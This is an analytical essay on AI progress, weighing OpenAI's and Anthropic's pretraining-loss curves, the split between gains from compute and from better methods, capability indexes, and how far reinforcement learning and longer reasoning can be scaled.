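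The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the pretraining loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019 and, from GPT-3.5 onwards, has calculated it on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. Answers to public tests tend to leak into the training text, and using private code guards against this.

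The table's values come from Pachocki's post, as collected in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German website about AI. The middle column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave the actual next token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
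| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.80 | over 45% | large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | further abilities, of a kind he can't name |

Pachocki says the mathematical results came suddenly. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing open problems began to appear one after another in a single thread on the company's internal chat. He thinks a similar change could come to pretraining research as early as 2027. However, the link between a loss of 0.76 and solved problems was drawn only afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear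 at which loss. The expectation for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 therefore rests on the general pattern that lower losses have brought new abilities.

### A long flat stretch, then a steep fall

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and then became rapid, with a very large gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased model.

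GPT-4.5 was the one clear improvement in OpenAI's pretraining between 2023 and the end of 2025, and it was also the one model that OpenAI had made larger. Its loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. Many people nevertheless took GPT-4.5 as proof that scaling had stopped working.

Several points on the flat stretch are also less independent than they look. A base model is the result of pretraining, before RL and other later stages, and companies often build several products on one base. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's base models of that period and describes most of the company's other releases as modifications of one another. For example, the reasoning model o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o, about 0.904. Products with the same loss may come from one pretraining run that OpenAI reused, rather than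 from repeated failed attempts to improve.

The models also kept improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time companies began using more RL and letting models reason at length, although one of its four measures showed no change of pace. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

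In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data, plotting loss against each model's release date. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate. If the faster rate continued, a developer at 0.76 would reach the window of 0.68 to 0.70 within four to six months.

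The sevenfold figure is less certain than the change itself. OpenAI published losses for 13 models, few of them from after the bend, and METR's line has four parameters: a starting level, two slopes and the date where they meet. The slower slope also averages two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, as much as the fitted line falls between 2022 and early 2026, so there was almost no trend after GPT-4 apart from GPT-4.5. METR has since updated its analysis and now puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology news site.

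Release dates also distort the chart. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. If the company now releases its models sooner after pretraining, several improvements will appear closer together on the chart, and recent progress will look faster than it was.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published the losses of Anthropic's models on 4 December 2026 in response to Pachocki. They also fall over time, but without the long pause in OpenAI's. METR's researchers judge that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. They think part of the difference comes from the years before 2026, when, according to Techkoll's summary, OpenAI's loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling.

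The loss values can't show which company is ahead. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan noted that each laboratory measures loss on its own codebase, and some code is easier to predict. Even a mediocre model gets a low loss on repetitive code with strict conventions.

The companies also divide text into tokens differently, which can change the loss, or average error per token, even when two models predict equally well. Suppose a model's errors on a file add up to 910 units, and its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides the file into 1,000 tokens. Its loss is 0.91. A second model predicts the file equally well, but its tokenizer makes longer tokens and divides the file into only 970, so its loss is 0.94.

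Comparing the shapes of the curves is safer. A different tokenizer would multiply all of a company's losses by roughly the same factor, so the ratio between its earlier and later slopes would stay roughly the same. The difference between OpenAI's sharp bend and Anthropic's gentler one is therefore informative, although their losses on a given day can't be meaningfully compared.

### Is the bend real?

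Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote about the scaling paradox, worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it's possible. He points out on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out code is small.

A small test set is less of a problem here than in an opinion poll, because every model is tested on the same code. If that code happens to be unusually easy, it is easy for all of them, so the differences between models are more reliable than the individual values. Chance could move a single model's result a little, but it would be unlikely to produce a steady fall across a series of models. The bigger problem is that a small sample of one company's software is a narrow kind of text, and progress on it may be faster or slower than on other text.

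A change of tokenizer may also have affected the losses. OpenAI moved from a tokenizer with about 100,000 possible tokens, used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to one with about 200,000 for GPT-4o, and the published losses may not be adjusted for this. A larger vocabulary usually means longer tokens, and so a higher loss per token for equally good predictions. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.88 on GPT-4's scale, and there would have been some progress between the two models that the chart doesn't show. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't have caused a fall that began in 2026.

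A change in the training data could also have lowered the loss on OpenAI's test, because the test consists of code and the newer models may have been trained on more of it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) lists the choice of how much code to include among the likely sources of future gains. Because training data can affect loss in this way, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models trained on different collections of text by testing them on questions, not by measuring their loss on a fixed dataset. OpenAI's chart does compare models by their loss on a fixed dataset. Its recent models were built when programming was the industry's most valuable product, so a shift towards code is plausible.

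Such a shift could exaggerate the bend, but it probably didn't create all of it. The models with the lowest losses also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and extra practice at predicting software doesn't obviously explain that. Broader measures give OpenAI's chart less support, since neither Epoch AI's capability index nor a similar one from METR shows a bend in early 2026. In a research note that Techkoll describes, METR staff suggest that models also differ in how well they use the extra tokens they write while reasoning. If so, those indexes could have kept rising during the flat years for reasons that the loss doesn't measure, which would explain why they show no sudden jump in 2026.

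### A failed scale-up and a catch-up

In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI's bend needs no special explanation because it matches what was already public. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. In about March 2026, close to the date of METR's bend, it had a new base model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had far more computing power than its last successful run had used. Once it had fixed its pretraining, it could apply the saved-up research and the spare computing power within a few months.

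gw guesses from the labels on Pachocki's chart that the model behind a prominent mathematical result shares its pretraining with GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, there would be five or six months between Spud and the next base model, which is long enough for one of a company's largest training runs, since outsiders estimate that these take three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the leading hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

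We can test this explanation against Anthropic's curve, which gw could not have used. If OpenAI's progress accelerated because it was making up lost time, a competitor that had lost no time should show a steadier decline in loss, and Anthropic does. But Anthropic's loss apparently fell somewhat faster in 2026 too, and a failure inside OpenAI can't explain that. So the catch-up probably explains why OpenAI's curve bends so sharply, and something that affected both companies explains the smaller acceleration they share.

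More computing power may explain why the loss began to fall quickly in 2026. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had expected the growth in training compute to continue until that year, when AI companies would each have a data centre site drawing about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The commenter gave the example of the site in Abilene, Texas, which Crusoe and Oracle built for OpenAI. However, McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. This makes it harder to attribute the faster fall to the size of individual runs at Anthropic, unless the exceptions caused it.

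Better methods are the other candidate. Patel and Han trained small models with each year's published recipes and public datasets. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, these gains multiplied efficiency by 44 in six years, or by about 1.9 a year. The experiments were small, with runs of up to 1e19 FLOP, and the large laboratories' private methods may have improved faster.

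Over two years, improvement at a factor of 1.9 a year gives a factor of 3.5, and the industry's usual fivefold annual growth in compute gives a factor of 25. A company that missed both during a two-year delay and then caught up all at once would improve as if it had increased its compute nearly 90-fold, which is more than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This would require no new discovery. It would still show that larger runs pay off, because most of the 90-fold factor comes from compute.

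### Loss against time

Both companies' charts plot the loss against dates, not against the compute each model took, so a falling curve is compatible with almost any return on scale. A company might have used a hundred times more compute for each small improvement, or it might have used the same amount with better methods. The flat stretch is also ambiguous, because OpenAI's standard models stopped getting much larger in those years, which may be why the loss stopped falling.

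It is hard to work out the compute behind OpenAI's losses because nobody knows how low the loss on its test code can go. Pachocki concedes this weakness of the measure, according to KIberblick. Near that floor, a small fall in loss would represent a very large improvement. The next table estimates, for three assumed floors, how much more compute than GPT-4 a developer would need to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 using GPT-4's methods. The estimates use the rate from the 2022 scaling law, which is based on other text, so they show only how much the answer depends on the floor.

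| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at 0.91 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Increase in compute | Total, starting from GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 6.5× | 1.4e26 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 21× | 4.3e26 |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 300× | 6.4e27 |

Pachocki's chart is consistent with all three floors. With either of the two lower ones, a run no larger than the largest publicly known one would be enough. With the highest, the developer would need a run more than ten times that size, and better methods must account for much of the improvement.

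The same gap limits what we can conclude from the data about the sceptics' claims. In November 2026 a panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that commissions a review of the field every five years, judged that scaling is meeting limits. If that means that pretraining has stopped producing better predictors, OpenAI's figures are strong evidence against it. At METR's rate, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.12 between February and November 2026, 1.5 times the fall between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The data support Raschka's view, which he held throughout 2025, that pretraining was dull rather than finished.

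The losses are consistent with the panel's judgement if it means that each improvement takes more resources than the last, which the scaling laws have implied from the beginning. The losses don't reveal shortages, because a laboratory can report an excellent loss in the same year it runs out of suitable text or electricity. They also don't resolve Marcus's older complaint that they measure the wrong quantity. According to KIberblick, researchers at Google DeepMind showed in January 2026 that a lower perplexity doesn't always mean a better model, and Kaplan values the loss mainly as a research tool, for instance to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. After seeing OpenAI's chart, Raschka asked only for the same plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis, which would show directly the gain from each increase in compute.

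## How much of recent progress came from scale and how much from better methods?

No laboratory has published the plot Raschka asked for, so outsiders must estimate how much of each improvement came from extra compute. They usually work out how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer one. If a training recipe from 2023 takes 1e25 FLOP to reach a certain loss and one from 2024 takes 4e24 FLOP to reach the same loss, the newer recipe is 2.5 times as efficient.

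Effective compute is the compute a developer uses multiplied by this efficiency. Suppose the developer in the example also raises its training compute fivefold, from 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP. Its effective compute grows by a factor of 5 × 2.5 = 12.5, so the new model should be as good as one trained with the old recipe on 1.25e26 FLOP. Because the two factors multiply, researchers compare their contributions on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of 5 is 64% of the logarithm of 12.5, so they attribute 64% of the gain to compute and 36% to better methods.

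### A 22,000-fold gain that small experiments couldn't find

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known early estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They collected more than 200 published test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and tokens count for more each year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year. The 95% interval was wide, at 5 to 14 months, or a gain of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold per year. Compute grew faster still, and they attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to it.

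Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the innovations behind this estimated gain, which they put at 22,000-fold over the whole period. They removed key innovations from small modern models and measured the loss in efficiency. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. From the literature, they judged that the ones they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten. That left well over 99% of the supposed gain unexplained.

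They found most of the missing gain by comparing LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. Most language models before 2017 were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Transformers, which replaced them, can look back directly at every earlier token. As compute increased, the transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's, so its advantage kept growing. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^−a for a transformer and as C^−b for an LSTM, where C is training compute. The LSTM then needs more compute to match the transformer, by a factor proportional to C^(a/b − 1). If a were 20% larger than b, that factor would grow 1.6 times with every tenfold increase in compute, and 6.3 times with a ten-thousandfold increase.

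Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to the largest models and could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, most of it from the transformer. The only other invention whose value grew strongly with scale was the Chinchilla correction, which was to train on more tokens per parameter. Most of the efficiency gains of those eleven years are available only to developers with very large budgets. Someone still training models of the size common in 2012 would have gained less than a hundredfold.

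This makes it hard to divide the credit for a gain between scale and methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a sparse design improves efficiency 1.1 times at 1e20 FLOP and 4 times at 1e25. A developer who scales up before adopting the design sees a fourfold gain from the method. One who adopts it before scaling up sees only a 1.1-fold gain from the method and an unusually high return on the extra compute, though both end up with the same model. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their efficiency every few months, in which case compute barely changes between measurements and the problem is small. It is much larger in a comparison that spans a decade, like the one by Ho and colleagues.

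### How fast are methods improving now?

Recent estimates differ widely. Patel and Han's estimate for public methods, a gain of 1.9 times a year, is at the low end. Dario Amodei guessed in an essay of January 2025 that the rate had risen to about four times a year. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from 2026, attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to better algorithms, and the rest to more training compute and more spending on data. In December 2026, McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain to algorithms, without giving a rate, and said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

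Patel and Han's figure could be too low because inventions that need scale barely help in training runs as small as theirs. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefits of many inventions other than the transformer depend little on scale, and the transformer was already standard in 2019. Secrecy probably leaves a larger gap in the evidence, because outsiders can't check how much the companies' private methods help.

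A claim such as "60% to 80%" also depends on how quickly compute is growing. The next table applies three rates of efficiency gain to two periods. The first is the 5.4 years from GPT-2 in 2019 to Llama 3.1 in 2024, when compute grew 38,000-fold. The second is the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, when the compute used in OpenAI's largest training run grew only threefold.

| Assumed efficiency gain per year | Compute's share, GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 | Compute's share, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 |
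|---|---|---|
| 1.9× (Patel and Han) | 75% | 46% |
| 2.8× (Ho and colleagues) | 65% | 35% |
| 4× (Amodei) | 58% | 28% |

At every rate, compute accounts for most of the progress in the first period and less than half in the second. The share from methods can double even if methods improve no faster than before. The estimates from 2024 and 2026 may therefore disagree less than they appear to, because growth in the leading companies' training runs slowed between them.

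All these shares refer to the loss, so they leave out whatever RL adds.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

The clearest evidence on RL comes from comparing models with nearly the same pretraining loss. Kaplan did this in his December 2026 post, using OpenAI's published losses and the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Both versions combine many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates an ability θ for each model, along with a difficulty b and a steepness a for each benchmark, so that the expected result is

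score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half of it right. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The losses and AECI scores below are Kaplan's figures, as given in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column shows Epoch's own published scores.

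| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Epoch's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, released eleven months apart, the loss hardly changed but the score rose by 22 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Nearly all of this gain must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining, mainly RL and letting the model reason at length before answering. Anthropic gained ten points the same way over the eight months spanning its three Sonnets.

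OpenAI also tried larger pretraining, with GPT-4.5. This gave the model a clearly lower loss and a score ten points above GPT-4o's on Epoch's index, but still twelve points below o3's. Better training methods may account for some of those ten points, since GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released two months later at a small fraction of the price, scores 137.5, level with GPT-4.5. The review *AI in 2025* estimates that post-training is roughly 30 times as efficient as larger pretraining at the margin, and attributes this more to the cost of serving big models than to any failure of pretraining. The factor of 30 is a rough judgement, but an advantage for post-training is consistent with the table.

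Kaplan had a reason to choose these examples, since he was arguing against relying on loss alone to limit AI development. Faisal notes that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. But the losses are OpenAI's own, and Epoch's scores for all seven models are within two points of Anthropic's. Kaplan concludes that a low loss tends to guarantee some minimum level of ability but doesn't set a maximum. The examples support the claim about a maximum much better than the claim about a minimum, because they show what RL can add at a given loss but provide little evidence of how a low-loss model would do without good post-training.

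The comparison also doesn't separate scale from methods. OpenAI said it used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and both models use far more tokens per answer than GPT-4o. Some of the 22 points therefore came from additional compute, used for RL and for generating answers instead of for pretraining.

Comparing total training compute avoids part of this problem. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 5e26 FLOP to train and scores 146.9 on Epoch's index. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scores 157.7. In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov thinks the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 were probably trained with less than 1e26 FLOP, and McCandlish's figure includes RL. If Nesov is right, Anthropic scored about 11 points higher within a year, using less than a fifth of the training compute. xAI may have used its compute unusually badly, and the figure for Anthropic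 leaves out experiments and any larger model that wrote training data. But a gap this large would be very hard to explain without better methods.

### Did progress speed up because of reasoning models?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has since risen fairly steadily, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that answer without reasoning first. In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to several measures and found a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as steep.

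Some evidence suggests that the acceleration began before o1-preview. An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed it in April 2024, five months before that model's release. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar point about the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. The faster trend there seems to have started in February or March 2024, and it includes several models that don't reason at length. In Epoch's table of scores, the best score without reasoning rose by only 1.4 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by ten points in the next eleven months. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year and a fast one, although GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points either way.

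Something other than long reasoning was therefore probably helping by the middle of 2024. Epoch AI warns that several changes came within a few months of one another, including heavier use of RL and more inference compute, and that it can't separate their effects with its data. It also found the speed-up mainly in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and RL is easiest to apply. WeirdML, the only measure without a speed-up, gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and companies haven't trained much for that setting. The gains are real, but they appear mostly where developers focused their training, so 14 points a year may exaggerate how quickly models improved at everything else.

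In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024, nostalgebraist objects to reading the frontier as a single trend. The acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose models then led the field, and Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once and then stayed about constant, so the industry has not sped up twice. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies gained from the same change, large-scale RL for reasoning, but that Anthropic did so later. Many people instead credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with its research.

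Epoch's scores support the later date for Anthropic. The company's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second rate covers only eight months, so an error of three points in the last score would change it by four or five points a year. Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation works only if the company's RL remained small for some months after that.

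### Why didn't capability scores jump in 2026?

OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in early 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, changed pace then. In a METR note on this discrepancy, published on 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich start from the idea that models differ in how well they use extra tokens. According to Techkoll, they add that the balance between this skill and the quality of the base model has shifted over time at OpenAI. Both indexes let models use tokens flexibly, so they reflect improvements in either.

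On this account, better use of long reasoning raised OpenAI's scores while the loss was flat. In 2026 the loss fell quickly, but scores kept rising at a similar pace because improvements in token use contributed less. The equal-loss comparison fits the first part of this account very well. METR says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its reports and does not necessarily represent the view of the whole organisation.

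The second half fits the numbers less well. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored ten points higher. If the lower loss accounted for all ten points, METR's rate for 2026, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year, should have added more than 50 points a year by itself. The frontier was rising by 14 points a year. So either models became much worse at using tokens, which seems very unlikely, or a lower loss adds far fewer points than the GPT-4.5 comparison suggests. GPT-4.1 scored as high as GPT-4.5, which supports the second explanation.

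It may also take months of RL before a better base model shows what it can do. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scores 174 on the ECI according to a dashboard by Globaia, which leaves open whether this jump is a one-off or the start of a steeper climb. The score is not directly comparable with the 162 that Fable 5 had in the summer, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. On the same dashboard, GPT-4 has 122 points instead of its earlier 126. Testing OpenAI's models with a fixed number of output tokens would be a better check on METR's idea. If the idea is right, the acceleration of 2024 should shrink under that restriction and a new one should appear in 2026.

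### Compute inside the better methods

Researchers find better training methods by running experiments, and large experiments need a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute went to experiments and other behind-the-scenes work rather than the final training runs of released models. If scale is measured only by the compute used in those final runs, the contribution of much of the industry's compute is therefore credited to better methods.

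*My picture of the present in AI* similarly treats experimental compute and researchers' labour as the two main inputs to algorithmic progress. How far one can replace the other is unclear. If good ideas are scarce, a company with few chips and excellent researchers might keep up. If ideas are plentiful and testing them is the bottleneck, a halt in the growth of compute would also slow the development of better methods. Gundlach and colleagues' result makes the second possibility more worrying, because a method that helps only at large scale is hard to recognise in a small test. When the transformer appeared in 2017, a laboratory with no prospect of much larger runs had less reason to adopt it.

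RL also blurs the distinction between scale and methods. Training a model on problems with checkable answers is a method, while training it on ten times as many of them is scaling. Kaplan's equal-loss comparison captures both. Reasoning models also use inference compute to write longer answers, and no measure of training compute includes it.

### Was scale the main lever?

The premise mostly holds for 2019 to 2024. Growth in training compute accounts for more than half of the improvement in loss at each of the three rates in the table above, and much of the transformer's value came from the size of the models built with it. Better methods also mattered a great deal, but without far larger training runs they would have produced much weaker models.

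The premise that progress comes mainly from scale has been wrong since late 2024 if "scale" means the size of pretraining runs. OpenAI gained 22 points with no change in loss, and Anthropic apparently passed Grok 4 with a fraction of its training compute. The premise may still be right if "scale" includes RL, inference and experiments. Spending on all of these grew quickly, but no public data show what share of the gains they produced. To predict a slowdown from a limit on scale, a sceptic now has to show that compute for all these uses is running out, because pretraining, the main source of progress in 2020, is only one of several in 2026.

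## How far can reinforcement learning and longer thinking be scaled?

The 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 came with almost no change in pretraining loss, so developers can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. But reinforcement learning and longer thinking also use computing power, and both have diminishing returns.

### How RL makes a reasoning model

A pretrained model can solve some maths problems, but not reliably, because it has learned to continue text rather than to get answers right. To improve it with reinforcement learning, a developer collects tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or coding problems with tests. The model attempts each task several times. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 16 attempts per problem, each with up to about 12,000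 tokens of reasoning before the final answer. The program scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0.

Training compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. The training program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts a little more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. The adjusted model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats thousands of times. Habits such as checking a sum or abandoning a bad approach become more common because attempts that include them succeed more often. Reasoning tends to get longer for the same reason.

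If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. RL therefore needs problems that the model can already solve occasionally, and a supply of new, harder ones as the model improves.

### An S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues, a team from Meta and several universities, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s to find out how the gains from RL grow with compute. In most experiments they trained a model with 8 billion parameters repeatedly on about 52,000 maths problems and tested it on 1,000 others. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

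R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after RL compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the plateau the model approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of runs, B was about 2. A model on that curve goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain with a fourfold increase in compute, and another fourfold increase takes it to 98%.

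When the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run, it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Even at full speed, the chips in that run could have done only about 9e23 operations. That is a few hundred times fewer than Grok 4's RL used, if RL took about half of that model's training compute.

Several choices changed the plateau. The chips that generated the attempts and the chips that trained on them calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the plateau from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model reason for longer and training on more problems at once also raised it, though progress was slower at first. Many other popular refinements mainly changed how quickly the model reached its plateau.

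A later update of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) ranks model size as the factor that most affects RL results. A sparse model with 17 billion active parameters outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute, and its performance levelled off at a much higher point.

A plateau of this kind is specific to one model and one set of problems, so a developer who reaches it can make further gains by switching to a stronger model or harder problems. Microsoft AI (2026) describes designing the RL for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to keep scores rising over many thousands of steps, by about the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. Scores also rise this way in the middle of an S-curve, so a steady rise can't be used to tell how far away the plateau is.

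### One bit per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), Toby Ord argues that RL is a very inefficient way to learn. He compares how much new information a model can get from each token in RL and in pretraining. In pretraining, every token provides some. Picking one token out of the 100,000 that GPT-4 can use takes about 16 bits, but a trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that it learns at most about 3 bits per token for most of the run. The scaling laws support his estimate, since they predict a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, which is 2.8 bits per token.

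An RL attempt that is marked only as a success or failure provides at most one bit of information, and less if the result is easy to guess. An attempt with a 5% chance of success provides 0.29 bits on average. Ord assumes that early reasoning models typically used 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that would take a person an hour or more, he guesses that an attempt needs about a million tokens, so the model gets less than a millionth of a bit from each token. Ord concludes that moving from pretraining to RL reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

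These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, as Ord acknowledges, and it may learn much less in pretraining. A developer can also give partial credit, which provides more than one bit per attempt. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether a proof works is probably more useful to know than the exact wording of an online comment.

The gap alone also can't explain why additional RL would bring poor returns. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, its curve would be further to the right on a logarithmic chart but just as steep. The curve becomes shallower only if that multiple grows during training, as it might when attempts get longer.

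Ord suspects that RL mostly sacrifices breadth. Pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen to test, whereas RL makes them much better at the tasks developers select. Khatri and colleagues found that RL on their maths problems also raised scores on AIME, but AIME is still competition mathematics, and unfamiliar games are a harder test of breadth.

### When RL was almost free

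Ord's second argument is that scaling up RL improves performance more slowly than scaling up inference. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord compares two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1, which plot the model's AIME score against RL compute and against inference compute. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. A later OpenAI chart is consistent with this, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

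At first, developers could greatly increase the compute they used for RL without adding much to the total, because they had been using so little. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. The table shows how much each tenfold increase in RL adds to total training compute, starting from 1% of pretraining compute.

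| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 times | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 times | 101 | 9.2× |

The first two increases make RL 100 times larger while only doubling total training compute. The next two need about 50 times as much compute as everything before them. A company can raise RL from a tiny share of its training compute to an equal share only once. xAI seems to have done so by July 2025, when a chart at the launch of Grok 4 showed roughly equal amounts of compute for RL and pre-training. Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more jump from RL and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

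Ord also estimates that RL compute would have to grow a million-fold to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. This estimate is much less reliable, because it combines the slopes from OpenAI's charts with a separate rule for how much inference compute can substitute for pretraining compute.

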